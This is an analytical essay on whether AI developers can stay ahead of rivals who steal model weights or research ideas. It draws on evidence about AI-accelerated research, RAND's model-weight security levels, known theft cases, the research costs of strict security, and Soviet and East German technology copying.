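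The estimate of f is the weakest part of the calculation. A rival that could never have built the stolen model may not know how to improve it, especially if it has the weights but not the training methods. Its progress could then be slower than before the theft, but it could also be faster, since the rival can use the stolen model to help train its next one.

If the thief also leaves a spy behind, the lead grows back at 4 points a year only until it reaches the limit set by the continuing leak. With a total delay of six months, that limit is 7 points, which the leader reaches after 21 months. To be 10 points ahead again, the leader would have to advance at 20 points a year or lengthen the delay to more than eight months.

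### A stolen system that does research

If the stolen system can do AI research, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, the theft also raises f. Suppose the leader would advance at 7 points a year without AI assistance and at 14 with it. The rival, which has no comparable system, advances at 5 points a year. The leader pulls away by 9 points a year, so it could build a 10-point lead in about 13 months. Then the rival steals the system, and its progress doubles to 10 points a year. The leader loses its lead and now pulls away by only 4 points a year, so it needs two and a half years to rebuild a 10-point lead.

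AI that speeds up research also strengthens the case for going faster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this case in detail before rejecting it. Advocates of a race expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of thinking, to give whoever controls it a decisive advantage. Some of them also expect an "intelligence explosion", in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. A small head start could then become overwhelming. In the formula, if the leader's speed doubles and then doubles again, the value of a six-month delay rises from 7 points to 14, then 28.

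But this works only if the rival stays six months behind. A rival that steals the newest research system can use it to speed up its own research, starting from nearly the same point as the leader. The more AI speeds up research, the more each month of lead is worth, and the more the leader loses if theft erases that lead. It therefore matters how much AI already speeds up research.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

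METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that rate of doubling, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, and a rival six months behind would have models with time horizons about a third as long as the leader's.

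The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, while the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be biased, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people.

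Completing long tests is different from doing research, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

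Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data of this kind to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. He compared estimates of the longest task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability. Those based on METR's trend were 33 times as high as those based on OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as high as those based on Google's. Part of the difference may arise because people at work sometimes give AI problems that no one could solve, while benchmarks mostly contain problems with known answers.

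Models are also weaker when a task calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. A thief who stole one of today's models would therefore get a lot of fast engineering but still need good researchers to decide what to work on.

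The most direct evidence of a whole company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

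The estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. But outsiders may see too little of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when one adds Anthropic's unreleased models, which are also the ones a thief would most want.

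Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Although Anthropic is one of the fastest-moving companies in the field, it evidently believes that its current methods would still be useful to others.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was more sceptical about progress at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It found no significant acceleration of the laboratory's AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of the work and wrote most of the company's production code. The laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In an interview the next month, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building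 its successors as a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an internal measurement, but both accounts could be true, because AI can be a major help with many steps before it noticeably shortens the whole process.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a clear speed-up on several measures of AI capability to the release of reasoning models in 2024. Developers across the industry soon adopted the method, so it sped up leaders and followers alike. If a method adds the same number of points a year to both, the leader needs just as long as before to rebuild a lead lost to theft.

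In the example of the stolen research system, the effect of the theft depends heavily on which estimate is used. If AI doubles a developer's research speed, the theft more than doubles the time the leader needs to build a 10-point lead. If AI makes research only 1.1 times as fast, the leader advances at 7.7 points a year, and the theft raises the rival's rate from 5 points to 5.5. Building the lead then takes about 4.5 years instead of 3.7. The leader still loses its existing lead, but the rival's faster research afterwards is a minor problem.

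### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how such a theft might happen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops a system that triples the pace of its algorithm research. In early 2027 Chinese agents copy the system's weights in pieces from many servers at once. According to the scenario's accompanying security forecast, they succeed because a fast-growing company tends to have defences against criminals well before it can withstand a determined state, and OpenBrain hasn't had time to catch up.

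Earlier in the story, China's planners consider stealing a weaker model but worry that OpenBrain would then tighten its security, leaving them with only one chance. If they wait too long, the security may improve anyway. A real thief could reason the same way, so a developer that expects to lose a model shouldn't assume it will be an old or unimportant one.

As soon as OpenBrain discovers the theft, it strengthens its security with help from the US government. The government also launches cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but they do little damage. OpenBrain's rapid progress keeps it ahead in this story, but later in the year its rival is only about two months behind.

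The scenario is a forecast based on numbers its authors chose, and recent evidence is mixed on whether those numbers are accurate. Mowshowitz interprets METR's findings about Anthropic to mean that AI research is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam calculates that AI in the original scenario reliably completes tasks more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Both could be right, because a company's overall progress can double even if its AI agents still need frequent help.

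### How far limited compute holds a thief back

Someone who steals a research system doesn't get the leader's chips. An advocate of outpacing can therefore reply that the rival's progress will stay slow, whatever it has stolen. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026), gives a way to estimate how much this matters, although it was written about Anthropic rather than theft.

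Cotra starts from the fact that AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, so to double overall progress they have to find improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. But finding improvements requires compute for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, which gives:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

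If compute stays the same, producing two to three times as much output takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easiest discoveries sooner, so she guesses that Anthropic's staff now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff informally reported working about 12 times as fast.

Under the formula, a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute, equally good human researchers and no AI would produce half the leader's research output, because the square root of a quarter is a half. But AI researchers also run on chips. With a quarter of the chips, the rival can run only a quarter as many copies of the stolen system, so it has less labour as well as less compute for experiments, and its output falls to a quarter of the leader's. If progress on the index followed research output exactly, the rival would advance at 3.5 points a year against the leader's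 14, and the leader would regain a 10-point lead in less than a year.

The amount of AI that researchers use suggests this shortage would be serious. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. A thief who wanted to give 1,000 researchers the median amount would need about $2.4 million worth a day, plus chips for experiments. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says rather loosely that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as the public does, so they can do much more with the same models.

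Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives reasons to trust this reply less and reasons to trust it more. Some economists think research can go no faster than its scarcest input allows. If so, more AI labour would have made little difference at Anthropic, where compute growth had not sped up. Progress roughly doubled anyway, so Davidson rules out the most extreme version of this view. A thief with a fixed stock of chips could therefore also speed up considerably. But Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. He adds that some new algorithms may work only in very large training runs, and a thief without enough chips for those runs would struggle to discover them.

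A state that has stolen a research system can also put nearly all of its chips into research, whereas a company with millions of customers needs much of its compute to serve them. If the leader uses a quarter of its compute for research, a rival with a quarter as much compute can match it by putting everything into research. The two would then progress equally fast from the same starting point, and by the formula for a single theft, the leader would never regain its lead. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and gathers its developers and many of its chips in one heavily guarded centre.

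The leader could respond by moving chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue it needs to buy more chips. It could also try to keep the rival short of chips through export controls. Export controls are a form of protection, so a leader that counts on the rival's lack of compute is not relying on speed alone.

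## How well theft can be prevented, and what prevention costs in speed

The argument for outpacing thieves assumes that nobody can stop leaks without sacrificing too much, and that protection slows the developer more than the thief. Whether these assumptions hold depends largely on who the thief is. A company can keep out most criminals with measures its staff will hardly notice. To keep out a determined state, the company might have to rebuild its data centres and change how its researchers work.

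### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND published a report on protecting model weights, for which it interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the requirements |
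|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and completely untargeted attacks | Standard security products, regular updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for any easy target | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, tools for using weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
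| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state wants the model. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve their greatest efforts for a handful of targets. A developer that pulls far ahead of its competitors gives foreign governments more reason to make it one of those targets, so it may need a higher level of security.

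In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Someone would first have to develop parts of it, such as special hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies. Even that help would not guarantee security. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, points out that China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, although the US government had strong reasons to guard them.

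The experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some told RAND that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. The premise that leaks are unstoppable is therefore plausible for theft by a few states but weak for theft by anyone else.

### How secure the leading developers are

Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed in February 2024 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart later estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. Google rated its own security for Gemini 2.5 at the second level, which fits both estimates.

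In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined a matching set of five levels for algorithmic insights. They thought many developers had probably already adopted the measures in the first two levels, and said developers could begin on the third now. None of these assessments is an audit, and a developer may be stronger in some areas than others. But the assessments all suggest that the leading companies had yet to try much of the protection available to them.

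Security can also improve quickly from a low starting point. According to Ladish, Anthropic had two part-time security staff in early 2022 and a few dozen people on its security team two years later.

### Known thefts and how they came to light

The software engineer Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing files about three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its large models. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, about 22 months after the thefts began. Google may have noticed the thefts sooner, so detection took at most about 22 months.

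In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*) and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

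The punishment came more than four years after the thefts began, and each trade-secret count could have brought up to ten years in prison. The prospect of a similar outcome may not deter other thieves much. But the case is poor evidence that leaks can't be stopped. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. SL3, which is well within a large company's reach, is meant partly to stop a single dishonest employee.

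Other losses became public much faster because somebody put the material, or the news of it, in the open:

- In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole source code and information about graphics chips from Nvidia, and boasted about it. Ladish thinks calling them a group of teenagers would be only a slight exaggeration.
- In March 2023 the weights of a Meta language model leaked online, and in January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models. RAND counts these as one definite and one arguable case of an irreversible leak of a leading model.
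- In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally released more than 500,000 lines of code connected with its programming tool, Claude Code. Within days a member of Congress was demanding answers, according to Sheridan (2026), in *Why Anthropic's Massive Code Leak Is Now a National Security Concern*.

Known cases of theft probably over-represent clumsy thieves and people who wanted attention, because spies have good reason to keep quiet. RAND found that most intrusions by the most capable hacking groups go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said the public never hears of the vast majority of top state operations. Ladish adds that most of the targets on leaked lists from the NSA, an American intelligence agency, had never appeared in public reports.

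Hidden thefts make it harder to outpace thieves as well as to stop them. A developer can't speed up in response to a theft it doesn't know about, and a spy who stays hidden for three years passes on three years of new advances. To rely on speed, the developer would have to assume that a leak is always under way and stay far enough ahead to allow for it.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

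A developer can keep a model's weights in a few closely watched places. Most employees who work with the model only need to send it questions or run experiments on it, so the developer can give them software that does this without letting them copy the weights. Large files are also slow to steal if the storage system's hardware limits how fast data can leave. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take at least 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit would not protect a training method, because a page describing it could be copied out in a fraction of a second.

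The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that need not disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. The experts were just as divided over how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought weights could never be secure unless that number fell to a few dozen at most, and others considered such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable.

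Guarding an idea is harder because the people who apply it have to understand it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that code, documents and people's memories each need a different defence. A developer can secure its code and still lose the method when an engineer talks about it at a conference.

Aschenbrenner nevertheless thinks that companies can keep ideas secret. His example is trading firms that bet on prices using mathematical models. People in the business told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their secrets. He also believes that only a few dozen people at an AI company need to know the details of any one breakthrough. The comparison shows that a valuable secret can be kept even when it is short enough to explain in an hour, but it is weaker evidence that the secret would survive a major intelligence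 operation, which a trading firm is less likely to face.

### The case for guarding ideas early

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that protecting ideas was more urgent than protecting weights. Stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much without the methods used to build it. But researchers were already discovering the methods that much more powerful systems would depend on. If a company started guarding its methods only once it had such a system, its rivals would already have had them for years. He thought these methods could be worth as much to a rival as ten times the compute, or more.

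Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and said they "may be succeeding". He gave no examples, and he was asking for government help that would benefit his own company. But the $100 million figure is plausible. A method that cuts training costs by 10 per cent saves $100 million on a $1 billion training run and $1 billion on a $10 billion run. So unlike a stolen model, which becomes outdated, an idea can become more valuable as training budgets grow.

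Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole the method before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterwards, even though the theft gave it no finished model.

This is the best argument for protection because it concerns lasting methods like the transformer, where outpacing works least well. An advocate of outpacing can reply that rivals often discover such methods themselves, and that secrecy then only delays them. That reply is convincing when several teams are close to finding the idea, but much less so when finding it would take them years.

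Aschenbrenner also predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within one or two years. That period has passed, but it is hard to know whether he was right, because a Chinese developer with a similar method may have stolen it or worked it out independently.

### What strict security does to research

Many protective measures barely hinder researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels of protection for insights to impose only a minimal burden, and they compare the third with what security-conscious defence contractors already do. At these levels, the premise that protection slows the developer more than it slows the thief is probably false.

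Unlike the first three levels, the fourth and fifth rely on compartments, which are groups whose members may not share certain information with anyone outside the group. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Even a successful spy would then learn only part of what the company knows, but the company's own researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas, would also be limited to part of it.

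Dividing a hundred researchers into five sealed groups of 20 cuts the number of pairs who can talk to each other from 4,950 to 950. Most of the lost conversations would never have happened anyway, but in some of them a team would have learned that its experiment had already failed elsewhere. Mistakes also last longer when fewer people can check the work, as Kantrowitz argued about secret projects in general.

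Hiring gets slower too. The fourth level requires background checks to government standards, strict rules on foreign travel and a review of employees' social media posts. The fifth bans remote work on protected insights and includes living quarters on site. Some good researchers would refuse to work under these conditions, and the Seitz task force heard similar complaints from secret laboratories in 1970. The people who stayed would also spend more time waiting for permission to run an experiment or install a program.

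Restrictions on tools may come to slow developers more than any other security measure. At SL5, RAND would allow only software that the company had written itself or obtained from an extremely reliable supplier. AI assistants are a further difficulty because they help most when they can read a company's code and past experiments. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. If security rules ended that assistance, the pace would fall from 2 times to about 1.2 times what it was before the doubling, a slowdown of 40 per cent. A developer could avoid most of this loss by running the assistants inside each compartment, although each assistant could then use only the information in its own compartment.

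Strict security also slows work on making models safe. Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour need to experiment on the newest model, which a company would guard most closely.

### How large the slowdown might be

The published figures are guesses. Ladish supposed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. He also cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research could take up to five years. Aschenbrenner mentioned a 10 per cent slowdown, but only as an example. Neither RAND report gives a percentage for the loss of research speed.

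The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the highest levels of security would be costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the cost. Only one of the 20 people at the workshop was listed as an expert in AI research, and only one in AI safety. Most of the others specialised in security, so the group was well qualified to judge what would stop a spy but less qualified to judge how much research a company would lose.

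### Whether a delay is worth paying for

Aschenbrenner argued that American developers would do better to keep an advantage while working at 90 per cent of full speed than to work at full speed and have everything stolen instantly. He overstated the difference, because even after an instant theft the rival needs time to absorb what it stole. If that took four months and the leader advanced at 14 points a year on the Epoch index, its capability lead would be about 4.7 points. If security slowed the leader by 10 per cent but delayed each leak by two months, the lead would be 6.3 points. His conclusion still holds, but working at full speed would also preserve much of the lead.

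If a rival now needs six months in total to obtain and absorb an advance, security that slows the leader by 10 per cent makes up for the lost speed if it delays each leak by about three weeks. If Ladish's guess about the budget meant a third less research, SL5 would have to delay each leak by three months. That seems a modest requirement for a system designed to stop most top-priority operations, though the calculation leaves out the further time researchers would lose to the rules. Imperfect security can therefore be worthwhile even if every secret eventually gets out.

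The calculation changes if the rival does most of its own research. If the rival advances 12 points a year without stealing anything and the leader advances 14, the lead grows by 2 points a year. A 10 per cent slowdown for the leader reduces that growth to 0.6 points. Protection would then cut the growth in the lead by 70 per cent and prevent very little theft. The premise that protection slows the developer more than the thief is therefore strongest when the rival is capable and hardly needs to steal.

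Protection has other benefits that the formula leaves out. According to Ladish, advanced states can break into almost any target, but doing so is expensive, so they have to choose their targets. A developer that raises the cost may persuade some of them to go after others instead. Security that only a few states can defeat also keeps a model away from criminals and terrorists, which matters most when the model could help someone do great harm. A state that steals such a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists.

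No single company has enough reason to pay for all this. A developer that spends a third of its budget on security falls behind competitors that don't, while the whole country shares the benefit of keeping the model from foreign spies. Ladish and Aschenbrenner both make this argument. A rule covering every American developer would remove the disadvantage at home, though foreign rivals would still gain from any slowdown.

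A developer also cannot wait for a theft before it starts work on security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings and vetted staff can take years to arrange. A developer that puts off this work to move faster may build its most valuable system before it has a way to protect it.

### Guarding only a few things

A developer might avoid much of the slowdown by guarding its most important secrets very closely and the rest lightly. This could work well for finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that companies can already use proven technology to build highly secure centres for running models. These centres must limit outside connections, keep their software fixed and strictly control who may enter. RAND recommends them for uses like national security and emergency response. They would suit a government office that needs dependable answers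 from one model, but not researchers who change their software every day or a service with millions of customers.

The approach is harder to apply to ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, and they doubt that guarding a few "crown jewels" would be enough. They accept that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights. It would then protect its models but rely largely on outpacing competitors when it came to ideas. That would work for small improvements that competitors would soon find anyway, but it would leave the longest-lasting methods with the weakest protection.

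The company could make exceptions for methods that are likely to stay useful for years, are hard to guess from the finished product and require only a few people to know the details. But it would have to recognise these methods early, because researchers often learn how good a method is by letting other teams try it on larger models, and by then many more people know how it works.

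## What copying did for Soviet, East German and Asian chipmakers

The argument for outpacing thieves assumes that they take long enough to make use of what they steal that they stay behind. That assumption looks strongest in chipmaking, where the Soviet Union copied American chips for decades and never caught up. But spying did help East German industry, and two of the world's three leading chipmakers are now Asian companies that started as followers.

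### Why a chip is hard to copy

A factory builds a chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, machines print a pattern with light and then etch it or treat it with chemicals. An engineer with a microscope can work out the patterns from a finished chip, but not the temperatures, the purity of the chemicals or the settings the factory tried and rejected.

Small shortcomings in the manufacturing process add up. Suppose a chip takes 100 steps to make and a mistake at any step ruins it. A factory that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time produces about 37 working chips out of every 100. At 95 per cent, fewer than one in 100 works. A copier with a perfect design and a slightly worse process may therefore produce almost no working chips.

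Chip manufacturers improve with practice, so the first ones have an advantage. Flamm (2024), reviewing the historian Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, points out that the cost of each chip falls as a company's total output grows. Some chip companies tried to save money by letting competitors pay for the research and then quickly copying the result. Flamm says they typically did poorly, so the difficulty wasn't limited to communist economies.

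Copiers also had little time before a chip became outdated. The number of transistors (tiny switches) on a new chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. At that rate, a copy that took five years to make would have less than a fifth as many transistors as the newest chip.

### The Soviet decision to copy

In the early 1960s Boris Malin, a leading Soviet expert on semiconductors, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, put the chip under a microscope and told his engineers to copy it "one-for-one" within three months, according to Miller's account, which the processor website The CPU Shack (2025) quotes.

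Copying became a habit for Soviet chipmakers. According to an article reposted by the blog Free Market Alternative (2022), their tools used inches, although the country used the metric system, because this made American chips easier to copy. Western investigators repeatedly found replicas of Intel and Texas Instruments chips in Soviet military equipment.

The Soviet Union copied foreign technology even though it had excellent scientists. It built a city for microelectronics, Zelenograd, after two American engineers who had defected persuaded its leaders to invest. But it also set up a large system for acquiring technology from abroad. The VPK, the body that oversaw the defence industry, approved lists of what to collect. Spies, trade officials and scientific organisations then sought the items, and the defence ministries had to report on how well they were absorbing the technology. Air &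 Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* credits the two main intelligence services, the KGB and the GRU, with about 70 per cent of the most significant military-related acquisitions.

A CIA report declassified under the title *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* describes a second programme, which diverted goods from trade to build up entire industries, including microelectronics. By 1982 the Soviet Union had obtained complete industrial processes and equipment for making chips, according to material compiled by the Congressional Research Service (1982). It still lagged, even though it had much more to work with than a few samples.

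One reason, in Flamm's account, is that chipmaking kept splitting into more specialised industries, with separate companies supplying ever more complex machines and materials. The Soviet Union therefore had to import more kinds of them with each generation of chips. Western governments meanwhile tightened their export controls, and Big Think reports that the CIA made sure many of the American chips that reached Zelenograd were faulty. American speed alone therefore doesn't explain the Soviet failure, though Miller thinks people overstate how much export controls slowed the Soviet Union.

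### How far behind the Soviet Union was

American estimates from the 1980s vary with the technology:

- In the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, analysts judged Soviet magnetic disks to be about a decade behind. They expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, whereas an American company had delivered one in 1976.
- A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, gave a lag of about five years for technology available for future weapons, but as much as 15 years in some important areas of computing.
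- In early 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the overall Western lead at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

The 1983 estimate supports the case for outpacing less strongly than the figures suggest. It also found that the Soviet Union had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies, with considerable help from the West. But in computing, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind throughout the decade. Copying probably worked better where the technology changed more slowly.

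Flamm also doubts that the Soviet military was as badly off as Soviet industry. CIA analysts were mostly comparing chips on general sale, and they warned that laboratory models and military prototypes might be better. In the mid-1980s the National Security Agency found Soviet bugs hidden in electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. The earliest dated from the mid-1970s, and their circuits impressed the agency's engineers. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had imported enough equipment and materials for its military needs, though at very high cost, while civilian users faced shortages.

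Weapons and spying require far fewer chips than a consumer market does, so a country can make enough for them even with a very low yield. Having so few customers also helps explain why the lag persisted. Miller told Big Think that America's vast civilian market was critical to its success. Sales to millions of people paid for new factories and gave manufacturers the practice that made chips cheaper.

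Staying ahead cost money too. The Los Angeles Times cites Pentagon studies estimating that if the Soviet Union could obtain the technology that export controls denied it, its military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year. The United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to compensate. The Pentagon had an interest in defending the controls, but if its figures were even roughly right, the United States would have spent far more to offset a leak than the Soviet Union would have saved from it.

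### Know-how and the Bucy report

In the mid-1970s J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, led a Pentagon task force on exports that could help communist countries. For its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), separate subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that the know-how to design and manufacture a product mattered far more than the product itself.

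The task force ranked 17 ways technology moves between countries. The most effective was a turnkey factory, which a foreign company builds and hands over ready to run. Joint ventures and licences that came with extensive teaching were close behind. Product sales ranked near the bottom, and the subcommittees found that taking a product apart rarely revealed how to make it.

Teaching works better than a stolen document because the learner can keep asking questions, often for several years, as it tries out what it has learned and runs into new problems. A document covers only the problems its author foresaw. The task force thought the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe already had the trained people and supporting industries to benefit from such teaching, and mainly lacked a willing teacher.

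This supports the premise that taking know-how is not the same as using it, but the task force drew a different conclusion. Know-how can't be taken back once it is out, and whoever has it can use it to make further advances. A follower also tends to gain on the leader even without being taught, because it benefits from knowledge that spreads through the world as well as from its own work. The task force therefore wanted the United States to guard major breakthroughs closely while few people understood them. Like the Corson panel six years later, it considered fast-changing technologies the best candidates for controls. It also wanted vigorous research, so it was recommending both speed and protection.

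The ranking is a judgement by insiders, and the task force admitted it was somewhat arbitrary. Many members came from companies that stood to gain if the government stopped restricting ordinary product sales. But they knew the work first-hand. Gordon Moore of Intel, for example, was on the semiconductor subcommittee. The rankings were also similar across four very different industries.

### What East Germany gained from spying

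Countries usually can't measure what they gain from industrial espionage because the results are kept secret. East Germany is an exception because a database kept by its secret police, the Stasi, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate how much spying narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany. An earlier version with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the data and method in detail.

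The Stasi's database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989. Staff recorded the date, source and a few keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 of them to 16 industries. About two-thirds of these concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

For each industry they also estimated total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. They then related changes in the gap to earlier spying:

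change in gap over the next three years = −0.049 × S + other factors

Here S is the number of items received over the previous three years per million euros of the industry's output. The other factors include patent applications, the size of the gap at the start, and anything that affected one industry throughout the period or all industries in a given year. A rise of 1.4 in S, a typical difference between industries or periods, corresponds to a fall of about 7 per cent in the ratio of West German to East German productivity.

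The Stasi may have sent more spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only informants already in place in 1970, and again using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both estimates were larger than the original. They also checked whether East German spying appeared to affect the gap between West Germany and 18 other countries. It shouldn't have, and they found essentially no effect.

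According to the published version of the study, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The 2017 version implies a loss of about 6 per cent, so the estimated benefit depends a good deal on the details of the calculation. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

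East German electronics, the Stasi's main target, kept falling behind despite the spying. On the 2017 figures, West German productivity in the industry was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Without spying, the 1989 gap would have been 6.6 times. Spying had a large effect, but the West advanced too fast for it to close the gap.

In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. A sample arrived in June 1988 and the technology for making the chip in September, though the Stasi recorded the order as only partly fulfilled. The technology arrived nearly two years after the request, about as long as it took for the number of transistors on a chip to double, and East German engineers still had to build the memory chip.

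Spying had its largest effect in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany, and no clear effect where the country was furthest behind. Presumably engineers who were only slightly behind could understand and apply what they received. Most of the benefit came from items that the Stasi graded "very valuable", which made up under 3 per cent of those it graded.

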